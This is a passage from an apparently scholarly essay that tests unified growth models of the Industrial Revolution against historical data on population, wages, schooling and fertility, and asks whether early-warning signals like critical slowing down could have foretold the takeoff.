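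| Without poor relief | 0.33% | 48% |
| With China's starting levels | 0.13% | 28% |
| With China's birth rate | −0.15% | 5% |

England's actual performance was in the upper half of its simulated outcomes, so it was probably somewhat lucky. France, which started with 16 per cent of workers in manufacturing, reached an average of 36.5 per cent across its simulations and had less than a one in four chance of moving workers into manufacturing faster than Britain. Even China's best run was worse than Britain's actual performance and every English run.

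In the model, the English birth rate falls when people are poor, because the English married later in bad times. The Chinese birth rate stays at 4 per cent a year whatever the income. Voigtländer and Voth took that figure from the highest fertility recorded just before China's demographic transition, long after 1700. This assumption largely determines the result. In their calculation without shocks, a country that began with England's share of workers in manufacturing could have industrialised with population growth of up to 3.7 per cent a year, but for a country that began with 10 per cent of workers in manufacturing, the limit was 0.6 per cent.

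Those limits are thresholds, so this model includes both luck and a threshold. Good harvests may carry an economy over a barrier, as in the older theories of the poverty trap, and the birth rate and the capital stock determine how high the barrier is. The simulations also stop in 1850, so they give only the chance of industrialising by then.

A takeoff can depend on chance and still be practically certain in the long run. If growth had a 0.2 per cent chance of beginning each year, it would have an 86 per cent chance of beginning within a thousand years, but nobody could predict in which century. If the annual chance also rose with the size of the economy, as Hanson suggests it might, the likely dates would fall within a narrower range.

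### What would tell the accounts apart

The clearest way to compare the three is to plot growth rate against size, with both on logarithmic scales. Smooth acceleration gives one straight line, because the same percentage increase in size always goes with the same percentage increase in the growth rate. Hanson's modes give a staircase, with long flat stretches and steep rises between them. A threshold like Galor and Weil's gives a line that becomes steeper at a particular population and stays steeper as long as people can still speed up invention by educating their children.

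Below the threshold, technology in Lagerlöf's version of the Galor-Weil model follows the same relation as in Kremer's model. The two models differ only after the threshold is crossed, so even with perfect data on population and technology from before then, no one could tell them apart.

Data from after the Industrial Revolution should help, but the demographic transition soon interferes. Kremer tested whether the relation between population and growth changed in 1800. He found no clear break using all of his data, but could find one when he stopped in 1960. The result therefore depends on whether the sample includes two decades in which the demographic transition was already slowing population growth.

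Chance is even harder to test, because a test would require many similar economies, some of which took off while others did not. Once England had industrialised, other countries could copy its machines, so their takeoffs were not independent trials. A brief period of growth also does not show that an economy has crossed a threshold. Voigtländer and Voth mention the Italian republics, which declined after early growth, and the Netherlands, which stagnated at a high income. Contemporaries could have thought that both had crossed a threshold.

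Records of what people did are more useful than population totals. If a threshold in the speed of technical change led parents to send their children to school, schooling should have begun to spread in each country when technical change reached about the same speed, whatever the date, and it should have kept spreading. If schooling instead began to spread at widely different speeds of technical change, or rose steadily with no break, that would be evidence against Galor and Weil's threshold, even if world population had followed their model perfectly.

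## How well the models fit the historical record

Economists can check several predictions of unified growth models against historical records. Before the takeoff, better technology should have raised population while leaving income per person almost unchanged, and in most of the models technology should have improved at an increasing rate. In the models built on education, schooling should then have spread as technical change sped up, and births should have fallen as schooling spread. The evidence for flat incomes is fairly good, but the evidence that faster technical change increased schooling, and that this made families smaller, is much weaker.

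### More people, but not richer ones

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared the territories of modern countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better technology or better land should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes. To measure technology, they counted the years since most people in a country began to live by farming, because societies that began farming earlier had longer to develop writing, metalworking and cities. They judged land by its soil, its temperature and how much of it farmers can plough.

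Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.09 per cent more people per square kilometre, and 1 per cent more productive land went with 0.58 per cent more. These figures allow for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents. Because some other factor could have caused both early farming and dense population, Ashraf and Galor also made an estimate using only the differences in farming dates that came from how many domesticable wild plants and animals each region had. In the 96 countries with data on these species, the effect of a 1 per cent longer history of farming rose to 2.08 per cent.

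Income figures exist for only 31 countries in 1500, 26 in 1000 and 29 in the year 1. Across the 31 countries in 1500, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income. A 1 per cent increase in land productivity went with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 per cent more income. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

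With so few countries, however, a sizeable effect on income could have gone undetected. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of farming history runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so a country with twice as long a history of farming might have been a third richer, or no richer at all. The interval for population density in those 31 countries is wider, and the two overlap. The case for Malthus therefore depends on the best estimates, which differ by a factor of eight, and on the density results from the larger sample. Changes over time give it some further support, since countries whose technology advanced more between 1000 B.C. and A.D. 1 gained more people over the next thousand years, but hardly any income.

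The data are poor. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they assumed that advanced farming societies had many people, they built part of the correlation into the data.

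The income data raise a similar worry, since the economist Angus Maddison could have filled gaps by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence. Maddison denied doing so. Ashraf and Galor repeated their analysis with more weight on countries that have more frequent income data. The estimated effect of farming history on income in the year 1000 rose from 0.07 to 0.12 and came close to conventional statistical significance. The effects for the other two dates remained indistinguishable from zero.

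Even with perfect data, this test could not favour one unified model over another. As Ashraf and Galor point out, the prediction follows from Malthus's two assumptions alone, and Kremer, Hansen and Prescott, and Galor and Weil all make those assumptions.

### How quickly population used up the gains

Economists measure the strength of the Malthusian trap by its half-life, the time it takes for income to return halfway to its resting level after a disturbance. When the half-life is long, population growth erodes income gains so slowly that people can enjoy them for generations.

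Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2019), in *Malthus was right*, estimated the half-life from wages and population in up to 17 countries between 900 and 1870, and concluded that the trap was strong everywhere. Their VoxEU summary, *Taking Malthus seriously*, reports that incomes closed 2 to 3 per cent of the gap each year. This implies a half-life of 23 to 35 years, although the summary gives 11 to 12.

Most other estimates are much longer. *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau, 2023) used several income and population datasets covering many countries and found half-lives that clustered around 120 years and changed little between the eleventh and eighteenth centuries. Spain was an exception, at less than 50 years. For England, *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) found a half-life of 116 years if days worked varied over time and 354 years if they did not.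 It cites two earlier studies of England that found 107 and 431 years.

The disagreement comes partly from the data. According to Deseau, Madsen and colleagues filled gaps in mixed historical sources by interpolation, whereas he used the figures from the original sources. The longer estimates also make more sense demographically. Higher income leads people to marry earlier, have more children and lose fewer of them, but those children take fifteen or twenty years to join the workforce. A half-life of 25 years would require most of the adjustment to happen within about two generations.

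The Black Death does not settle how strong the Malthusian trap was. After 150 years, only 3 per cent of a rise in wages would remain if the half-life were 30 years, compared with about 40 per cent if it were 116 years. English wages did stay high for about 150 years, but plague kept returning and killing more people, which would have held wages up even if the trap was strong.

Galor lists studies of China, England, Germany, Italy, Spain and Scandinavia as support for Malthusian stagnation. Some found that population responded as expected, but slowly. In northern Italy between 1650 and 1881, population pulled incomes back only weakly, and Valencia's population recovered very slowly after Spain expelled the Moriscos, inhabitants of Muslim descent, in 1609. So population probably did respond to income, as the models assume, but took a century or more to offset a gain in income.

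A weak trap makes technical progress harder to hide. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, the wage at which the economy eventually settles follows the equation

log of resting wage = constant + μ / (α × γ)

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land in production, and γ is the response of population growth to income. With Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of 0.49 for α and 0.09 for γ, productivity growth of 0.4 per cent a decade eventually raises wages by about 10 per cent, and growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles them. Malthusian population growth can therefore hide very slow progress, but moderate progress over several centuries would have made people visibly richer. They suggest that this explains the long prosperity of ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic. If so, a long rise in income doesn't show that a society had left the Malthusian regime.

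### When English productivity began to grow

Wages and population can also show when technology began to improve. English wages rose after the Black Death and fell as population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that productivity had begun to grow.

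Bouscasse and colleagues turned this observation into an estimate. In the simplest version of their method,

log productivity = log wage + α × log population + constant

They estimated α at 0.70 by comparing the rise in wages with the fall in population across the Black Death, from the 1340s to the 1360s. At that value, if population grows by 10 per cent and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent, because the extra workers would otherwise have lowered wages.

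Their main result is that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590 and began to grow around 1600. The estimated growth rates after 1600 depend on what the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | Growth per decade, about 1600–1800 | Growth per decade, from 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 4% | 19% |
| Capital as well | 3% | 16% |
| Capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |
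| Capital, land becoming less important, and changes in days worked | 3% | 6% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the third version, in which productivity was 96 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Gregory Clark's series shows almost no gain over those 350 years, while the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 per cent. Clark found the fluctuations in his series hard to explain. Employment records support the date of 1600, since the share of workers in farming began its long decline at about that time.

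The date when growth began is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 60 per cent probability that it began before 1640 and a 73 per cent probability that it began before 1680.

### Can a late start fit a rising pace?

The apparent lack of growth over three and a half centuries does not necessarily contradict models in which technological progress speeds up throughout the stagnation, because very slow growth is hard to distinguish from none. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply that productivity grew by about 0.4 per cent a decade, which would have added only 15 per cent between 1250 and 1590. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that their data are compatible with this, since their preferred estimate allows for anything between a fall of 1 per cent a decade and a rise of 1 per cent.

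Their method would turn even a gradual acceleration into steps, because it assumes that average growth stays constant within each of three periods, sets the start of the last one at 1810, and estimates only when the middle one began. In the simplest version, growth does rise a little within the middle period, from 3.2 per cent a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2 per cent in 1640–1680 and 4.5 per cent after that.

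England's population history is a bigger problem for the models. In the models of Kremer and of Galor and Weil, equally large populations with no schooling should improve technology equally fast. England had about as many people in 1300 as in 1630, yet productivity was flat in the half century before 1300 and grew steadily after 1630. Galor and Weil apply their model to Europe as a whole, so they could reply that English inventors in 1630 drew on more people's ideas than inventors in 1300 had. Printed books, which spread after 1450, would have helped. But then progress also depended on how easily ideas spread, and population alone would have been a poor guide to how fast technology improved.

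An early start also affects several of the other models:

- Hansen and colleagues attributed the late arrival of factories partly to a long decline in the productivity of the old method after the fifteenth century. They relied on Clark's figures, and Bouscasse and colleagues find a much smaller decline between 1450 and 1600. The model can do without the decline, as its own experiments showed, but it has no factories until 1745 and so does not explain why growth began a century and a half earlier.
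- Lucas and Sáenz assumed that British technology sped up in 1640, which is close to the estimated date. They also assumed growth of 0.65 per cent a year, about three times the preferred estimate. The slower rate would still be enough for an escape in their model, which needs only about 0.08 per cent.
- Jones gave most of the credit for the takeoff to better property rights. In the simplest version of the English estimates, productivity rose by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680, before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 that many economists credit with making property secure, and growth did not jump afterwards.
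- Koschnick found that science and practical technique began to help each other around 1740. This may explain why growth continued and later accelerated, but it came too late to explain the start.

Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several causes closer to 1600, including printing, rising literacy, overseas trade and the transfer of monastery land to private owners. Their estimates cannot separate the effects of these causes, because they count as productivity everything that raises output apart from the inputs they measure, which would also include better institutions and profits from colonies.

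### Slow growth during industrialization

Output grew slowly even while factories were spreading. In *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, Crafts and Harley (1992) defended growth estimates well below those of earlier historians. According to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts estimated that national product per head grew by 0.31 per cent a year in 1700–60 and 0.35 per cent in 1780–1801. At the second rate, income per head takes about 200 years to double.

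The revision hardly changed the estimates of how rich Britain was in the middle of the nineteenth century. If growth before then was slower than historians had thought, Britain must have started out richer than they had thought, so more of the growth must have happened before the famous inventions. A later update with better data, *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023), again found that productivity was very slow to accelerate. Productivity growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and again a hundred years later.

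A slow start suits models with a gradual transition, but it doesn't settle how sudden the change in technology was. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of productivity growth after 1810 falls from 16 to 5 per cent a decade when they allow land to become less important. Coal made land less important as a source of energy, since people, draught animals and firewood all require land for food, fodder and trees. Between 1700 and 1850, the energy that England and Wales obtained from coal rose twentyfold, while energy from all other sources combined less than doubled. In the calculation, the importance of land falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. With land less important, extra workers lowered wages less, so a smaller rise in productivity can explain the rise in wages.

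Whether this counts as a productivity gain depends partly on the accounting, but it supports Hansen and Prescott's central idea that growth became easier once production depended less on land. Galor and Weil's model has no such shift, since land matters as much after the takeoff as before. But the match with Hansen and Prescott is loose, because their model leaves out energy and the English economy moved away from land gradually.

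The wages of unskilled building workers fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was growing. Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the gains, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to rapid population growth, which means that Malthusian forces were still holding wages down well after productivity had begun to rise.

### Did schooling make families smaller?

The best-known evidence for the quantity-quality trade-off comes from Prussia. In 2010 the economists Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann published a study of 334 Prussian counties, using data from 1849. Counties with more children in school had fewer births. Since smaller families might have caused the schooling, they looked for outside influences on each. For schooling, they used inequality in landownership and distance from Wittenberg. Martin Luther, who taught there, wanted ordinary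 people to read the Bible, and areas near the town opened schools earlier. For births, they used the ratio of men to women. They found that schooling and births each reduced the other. Births also fell further between 1880 and 1905 in counties that had more schooling in 1849.

This is good evidence that the trade-off existed, provided that Protestantism did not reduce births in some other way. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Galor and Weil's mechanism. Prussia had mass schooling before it had much industry, so faster technical change is very unlikely to have been the original reason for the schooling. German births did not begin to fall until after 1875, so the trade-off existed for at least a generation without causing a general decline.

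Raphaël Franck and Oded Galor tested the link between technology and schooling in nineteenth-century France. They compared areas with many steam engines to areas with few, and found that steam led to higher literacy and more education. Areas that were already rich or well educated might have bought more engines, so Franck and Galor relied on distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town where a mine installed the country's first industrial steam engine in 1732 and from which engines spread outward. But north-eastern France was more literate than the south-west long before steam power became common, so the result depends on how well the comparison allows for that earlier lead.

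A different explanation for smaller families is that fewer children died. Bar and Leukhina (2006), in *Demographic Transition and Industrial Revolution*, combined Hansen and Prescott's two methods of production with parents who choose how many children to have. They fitted the model to seventeenth-century England, then fed in the historical changes in productivity and child mortality, first separately and then together. In the model, productivity accounts for 73 per cent of the rise in income per head between 1650 and 1950 but hardly any of the fall in the birth rate over the same period. Lower child mortality accounts for 59 per cent of that fall.

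If this is right, growth and smaller families had largely separate causes, contrary to Galor and Weil's main idea. But in Bar and Leukhina's model, parents invest in their children by leaving them capital and land, and nobody goes to school. Bar and Leukhina note that Galor and Weil's mechanism would appear in their framework as a rising cost of raising children, which they left out of their experiments. They have therefore shown that productivity alone did not reduce births, but the effect of schooling remains an open question.

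Lower child mortality also explains less about growth than the 59 per cent figure suggests. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the same number of adult children. Births can therefore fall without population growth slowing, and unified models depend on that slowdown to let income rise.

### The order of events in England and France

English records give approximate dates for the changes that the models connect.

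| Change in England | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Productivity begins to grow | 1600 |
| Income per head grows by about 0.3% a year | Eighteenth century |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1810 |
| Average schooling reaches 5 years | Children born in the early 1850s |
| Births begin their lasting fall | 1870 |
| Average schooling reaches 9 years | Children born around 1900 |

Technology, income, schooling and births changed in the order that Galor and Weil's model predicts. The intervals between these changes are harder to explain. About 270 years passed between the start of productivity growth and the fall in births, and income had been rising quickly for two generations before families became smaller. Bar and Leukhina note that changes in English birth rates before 1870 came from changes in when people married and how many did. Married couples began having fewer children only after that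 date.

The first factory workers had little education, and many of the first machines suited unskilled workers. Clark raised a related objection in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). If new technology had made skills more valuable, employers should have paid skilled workers more relative to labourers, and parents would have had a reason to educate their children. In England the wage premium for skill did not rise during the Industrial Revolution, and it had been higher before the Black Death.

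Defenders of the theory reply that education became important only in a second phase of industrialization in the later nineteenth century. Galor's theory allows for this delay, because rising incomes at first outweigh the growing demand for schooling. *The empirics of economic growth over time and across nations* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2022) also addresses Clark's point, using a unified model fitted to England in which machines and educated workers make each other more productive. In this model, the premium for skill falls in the early phases of growth and rises later, so a premium that was not rising around 1800 does not contradict the theory. Capital also raises income moderately before births begin to fall, as happened in England.

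This reply is reasonable, but it gives schooling a smaller role. If education mattered mainly after 1850, it may explain why growth continued and why population growth stopped using up the gains, but not why productivity began to grow in 1600 or accelerated around 1810. Population alone would then have to explain the start of growth in Galor and Weil's model, and England's experience between 1300 and 1630 fits that part of the theory poorly.

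The later part of the model also fits France poorly. French births were already falling in the early nineteenth century, more than fifty years before English ones, although Britain industrialized first. If faster technical change had been the main trigger, English families should have shrunk first. Historians have suggested other causes for the French decline, such as the weakening of the Church and changes in inheritance law. If these explanations are right, births can fall without the model's mechanism, and the English decline could also have had another cause. German births began to fall less than a decade after English ones, even though Germany industrialized decades later, so people may also have copied smaller families from their neighbours.

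### One takeoff that spread

Dozens of countries have started to grow since England did, and their takeoffs may provide many tests of the models. Cervellati and colleagues used these later takeoffs more fully than most researchers have. They simulated many countries that were identical except for one starting condition, which determined when births began to fall. In the model, the best available technology improves quickly once the leading country takes off. The other countries can make full use of it only after their own births begin to fall and schooling expands, and they then grow faster than the leader did. Standard growth regressions give similar results on the simulated and the actual data. Real countries also adopted new technologies differently once their demographic transition had begun, which agrees with the model.

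Cervellati and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. Parents in their model choose between having children and educating themselves, whereas in most unified models they choose between having more children and educating each child more (the quantity-quality trade-off). Cervellati and colleagues say the two versions make similar predictions about education and births, so a good fit cannot show which choice parents faced.

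The later takeoffs are also better evidence of how growth spreads than of how it starts. If countries with better schools took off sooner after England, the reason could be that educated people invented more, or that they were better at running imported machines. Strong evidence from fifty followers can therefore show what helps a country catch up without explaining why the first takeoff happened.

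Economists have close to a single case for testing these models, England's takeoff, and they knew its outcome before they built the models. Several also chose parameters to reproduce the English dates. A model should at least match the English order of events, but models with quite different mechanisms can do so.

Some links in the theory are much better supported than others. Population absorbed most of the gains from technology before 1500, though probably slowly. Growth became easier as production came to depend less on land. In at least one country, smaller families had more educated children before the demographic transition. Economists still disagree about whether technology was speeding up before 1600, whether technical change caused the rise in schooling, and how much schooling contributed to the fall in births. France's early fall in births is among the hardest cases for the schooling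 models to explain because it began before industrialization had spread far.

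## What data from before a takeoff can and cannot reveal

Everyone who has tested these models already knew that England took off. Someone living before the takeoff would have had only the earlier data, and might have wanted to know whether something was building up that could end the stagnation, how far it was from the threshold, and when it would get there. Working out the distance requires knowing where the threshold is and how much has built up, and predicting the date also requires knowing how fast the gap is closing.

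### What each model would let an observer learn

The models give different answers, even for an observer with perfect records of output, wages and population.

| Model | Is something building up? | How far away is the threshold? | When will the economy cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | No, the barrier stays in place | The returns to education would show it | Unknown, because crossing takes a lucky shock |
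| Galor and Weil | Yes, population and technology speed up | Hidden while nobody goes to school | Hidden |
| Galor and Moav | Barely, because the mix of preferences changes so little | Hidden | Hidden |
| Hansen and Prescott | The records contain no trace of it | Hidden, although wages and capital costs show the productivity that factories need | Hidden, except that land may lose value shortly before |
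| O'Rourke and colleagues | Yes, if someone counts skilled workers | Hidden | Hidden |
| Lucas and Sáenz | Yes, income rises slightly | Hidden, because it depends on how much parents value education | Depends on the pace of technology |
| Kremer | Yes, population growth speeds up | No threshold at the start of growth | The growth rate gives a date for the end of the curve |

The unused technology in Hansen and Prescott's model is the hardest to measure from earlier data, because output, wages and population do not depend on a method that nobody uses. Even with six centuries of English data, Hansen and colleagues could not learn how productive factories would have been.

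An observer could still find out how far the new method is from being profitable by building a factory and running it at a loss. If a unit costs twice as much to make as it sells for, the method has half the productivity it needs. Suppose that 20 years later, at the same wages, a second trial brings the cost down to 1.85 times the price. If productivity kept growing at that rate, the method would become profitable after about another 160 years. But if slightly careless work in the second trial raised the measured cost by less than 3 per cent, to 1.9 times the price, the estimate would be 250 years.

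In Galor and Weil's model, an observer could see population and technology speeding each other up, but could not see how fast technology would have to change before parents started paying for schooling. Parents behave the same way when population is at 10 per cent of the level that triggers schooling as when it is at 90 per cent.

In Lagerlöf's version of the model, faster technical change makes old skills obsolete, and the size of this effect on wages depends on ρτ, the education that children get without any schooling. An observer who knew the exact formulas and could measure technology separately from wages could use this effect to work out ρτ and then the threshold. But even if the observer knows everything else, an estimate of ρτ that is 5 per cent too low makes the threshold population look a third too low, and one that is 5 per cent too high makes it look almost three quarters too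 high. If population grows by 0.3 per cent a year, as it did in England before 1800, the two estimates put the start of schooling about 320 years apart.

Kremer's smooth account has no such threshold, so an observer can calculate a date directly. In his simple formula, the number of years until population becomes infinite is 1 divided by the current annual growth rate. Growth of 0.1 per cent a year leaves 1,000 years, and growth of 0.2 per cent leaves 500. The rival estimates of average growth between A.D. 1 and 1500, 0.061 and 0.035 per cent a year, would imply about 1,600 and 2,900 years. An observer could not tell from either figure when income per head will start to rise.

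### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem, since a lake or a climate can change little for a long time and then shift abruptly. Some have looked for warning signs they could use without knowing what is building up. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) sets out the theory, which starts from how a system recovers from small disturbances.

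In the earlier example of a bifurcation, where x changes at the rate m + x², a small disturbance near the stable resting point shrinks at the rate 2√(−m). Half of the disturbance is gone after 0.35 units of time when m is −1, after 0.69 units when m is −0.25, and after 3.5 units when m is −0.01. At m = 0, where the resting point disappears, the recovery rate is zero. This slowing of recovery as m approaches zero is called critical slowing down.

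Nobody has to disturb the system on purpose, because weather, disease and other shocks do so all the time. Suppose each period's deviation from the resting point equals a times the previous one, plus a new random shock. Then

variance of deviations = variance of shocks / (1 − a²)

Slower recovery means that a is closer to 1. Each deviation then resembles the one before it more closely, and the effects of successive shocks add up because they fade more slowly. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, and at 0.99 it is almost 38 times as large as at 0.5. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and for rising autocorrelation, which is the correlation between successive measurements. In a simulation of a harvested population, Scheffer and colleagues found that autocorrelation was 0.76 far from collapse and 0.90 close to it, where the standard deviation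 was almost six times as large.

Some routes out of a poverty trap would produce these signs. In Buttrick's account, as the savings curve approached the population curve, capital per worker would take longer and longer to recover from a war or a bad harvest. In the model of Becker and colleagues, a shock pushes the economy over a fixed barrier. Recovery would not slow beforehand, because the economy stays at the same distance from the barrier until the shock arrives.

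When the signs do appear, they are better evidence that a threshold is approaching than of when the system will cross it. Scheffer and colleagues advise reading them in relative terms, as a trend, and warn that a random shock will often push a system over before it reaches the bifurcation. Similar signs can also precede milder changes, so they do not show how dramatic the change will be. Lakes and rangelands shift often enough for researchers to learn by experience where their thresholds are. Researchers have little such experience with the climate as a whole, and there was little to draw on before the first industrial takeoff.

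### Misses and false alarms

The 2009 review cited some encouraging cases. One analysis had found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined, and another had found that the variance of the brain's electrical activity rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. The epilepsy example has not held up well. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports that the expected slowing was absent.

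The early results may also have looked better than they were because researchers mostly studied systems known to have shifted. Such studies can reveal missed warnings but not false alarms. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The study used the data preparation that gave the signals the best chance of success, but most indicators still did no better than guessing. Methods that combined several kinds of plankton did slightly better, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly. Only four of the 18 plankton communities had gone through the kind of transition for which the theory predicts a warning, although many others had changed abruptly.

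In a test on honeybees, warning signs predicted by theory were of little practical use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, first showed that in standard models, a bee colony recovers more slowly from disturbances before it collapses. They then analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives, five of which had collapsed after a mite infestation. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. The average temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, scored 0.66.

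Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators reliably, but the simulations support the same conclusion. With one year of simulated data, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. With 27 years of data, a signal appeared after about 1,600 days, which is far too late to help a beekeeper.

Requiring a stronger signal before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more real transitions. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports this trade-off in laboratory populations. A low alarm threshold gave as much as 16 days' warning but had a false-alarm rate above 50 per cent. A higher threshold cut that rate to about 10 per cent but caught at most 65 per cent of the collapses.

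Even the better of these results would be weak evidence of a rare event. Suppose that one century in twenty comes just before a takeoff, and that an alarm sounds in 65 per cent of those centuries and in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 2,000 centuries, 65 would have a correct alarm and 190 a false one. An alarm would be right about one time in four, which is five times the original probability of one in twenty. That would make it worth knowing about, but too unreliable to justify a large bet.

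The errors can also be systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals without ever having a critical transition. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) warns against the opposite error of treating the absence of a clear signal as evidence that a transition is far away, because in a system with several interacting variables, the one that people measure may hardly slow down.

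### Why schooling would give no warning

Galor and Weil's model appears to be a good candidate for early-warning signals, since population rises slowly until the low resting point disappears. But schooling would show nothing. In Lagerlöf's version, if population L is held fixed, one generation's education e determines the next generation's:

next e = the larger of 0 and √((e + ρτ) × θL × τ × (1 − ρ)) − ρτ

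Below the threshold, the second expression is negative when e is zero or slightly above zero. So if a few more children than usual happen to go to school, the next generation still gets no schooling. The response to a small shock is exactly zero, even when population is at 99 per cent of the threshold.

Above the threshold, education settles where e + ρτ equals θL × τ × (1 − ρ). The slope of the formula at that point gives the response to a small shock:

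response = ½ × √(θL × τ × (1 − ρ) / (e + ρτ)) = ½

At any population above the threshold, if one generation has slightly more schooling than the resting level, half of the excess remains in the next generation. The fraction that carries over therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 as the economy crosses the threshold, whereas critical slowing down requires it to climb towards 1 beforehand. Anyone who tracked fluctuations in schooling would see a change only after schooling itself had started to rise.

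This happens because parents cannot choose less than zero schooling, which puts a kink in the formula. Switching circuits have similar kinks, and *Border Collision Bifurcations in Two Dimensional Piecewise Smooth Maps* explains that in such systems the number measuring the response to shocks can jump past the critical value instead of approaching it smoothly. The result does not depend on Lagerlöf's choice of functions. In Galor and Weil's original version, which has two stable states, the low state also has exactly zero schooling until it disappears.

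A large disturbance would be more informative. According to the formula, one generation's schooling has an effect on the next only if it takes up more than this share of a parent's time per child:

ρτ × (threshold population / actual population − 1)

With Lagerlöf's values, the required share is 13 per cent when population is at half the threshold and 1.5 per cent at nine tenths. So if churches or rulers paid for schools from time to time, an observer could compare the effects on the next generation. If smaller and smaller efforts were enough to have an effect, the threshold was getting closer. But the observer would need records covering many generations, and some way of knowing that the schools themselves had not improved.

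Population becomes more volatile in the early part of Lagerlöf's simulation. An observer who took this for the predicted warning would be right to expect a takeoff, but for the wrong reason. The swings almost vanish when Lagerlöf increases the time it takes to raise a child, yet schooling begins at about the same time as before.

Income per head is no easier to use, because preindustrial economies recovered so slowly from shocks. If an economy closes a fraction r of the remaining gap after a shock each year, an estimate of r from n years of data has a standard error of about √(2r/n). An observer would need data spanning about 23 times the original half-life to detect, at two standard errors, that recovery had become half as fast. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated a half-life of 116 years for England, which would require about 2,700 years of data. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*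 lists short records among the main limits of the method in ecology, where recovery usually takes much less time.

### How long it takes to notice faster growth

An observer could also simply wait for growth to speed up. But growth varies from year to year, so it takes time to distinguish a higher average from a run of good years. Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly growth and Δ the rise in its average, both in percentage points. The average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. The rise equals two standard errors when

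n = (2σ / Δ)²

The table uses round numbers for σ: 5 points for a farming economy with frequent bad harvests, and 2 for a rich modern one.

| Yearly variation σ | Rise in average growth Δ | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1 points (Western Europe after 1700) | 10,000 |
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 0.75 points (Western Europe after 1820) | 178 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 16 |

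The two European cases use Galor and Weil's growth rates for income per head.

The formula makes detection look too easy in two ways. It assumes that the observer knows the old average exactly, and it gives only about an even chance of detecting the rise after n years, because the estimate falls below the true value half of the time. Raising that chance to five in six requires replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3, which lengthens the waits from 400 and 16 years to 900 and 36.

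In another way it makes detection look too hard, because it treats every shock as permanent. After a failed harvest, a normal one usually brings income back up. If all shocks passed within a year, an observer could fit a trend line to the level of income and detect the change in about 13 years instead of 400. Real economies are somewhere between the two cases, since some shocks lasted much longer than a bad harvest. The Black Death, for example, affected wages for generations. Besides, 400 years of growth that is half a percentage point faster would make people seven times as rich, which anyone would notice without a statistical test.

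Under Malthusian conditions, population should be a better guide than income, because it absorbs most of the gains from technology and probably varies less from year to year. Galor and Weil report that total output in the United Kingdom grew by 1.1 per cent a year in the 120 years after 1700, and population by 0.7 per cent. If σ for population growth is 1 percentage point, a country that counted its people every year could have detected a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent in only 25 years. It would not have known whether better technology, fewer epidemics or earlier marriage caused the rise.

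Britain had no census until 1801. England's population had been growing for decades by around 1780, but the philosopher Richard Price was still arguing that it had fallen since 1688.

### What people expected at the time

Adam Smith treated population growth as the best sign of a country's prosperity, which made sense in a Malthusian world. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he argued that England had grown richer over the previous century, and complained that hardly five years went by without a book or pamphlet claiming to prove the country was in decline. But he thought each country could acquire only as much wealth as its soil, climate and situation allowed, and would then stop growing.

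Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor. Galor and Weil note the irony that humanity had begun to escape this trap shortly before he described it. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the next generation, still expected growth to end. He argued in his *Principles* of 1817 that a growing population has to farm poorer land, which makes food more expensive and lowers profits until nobody has a reason to invest. He thought better machinery and farming methods could delay this but not prevent it for good.

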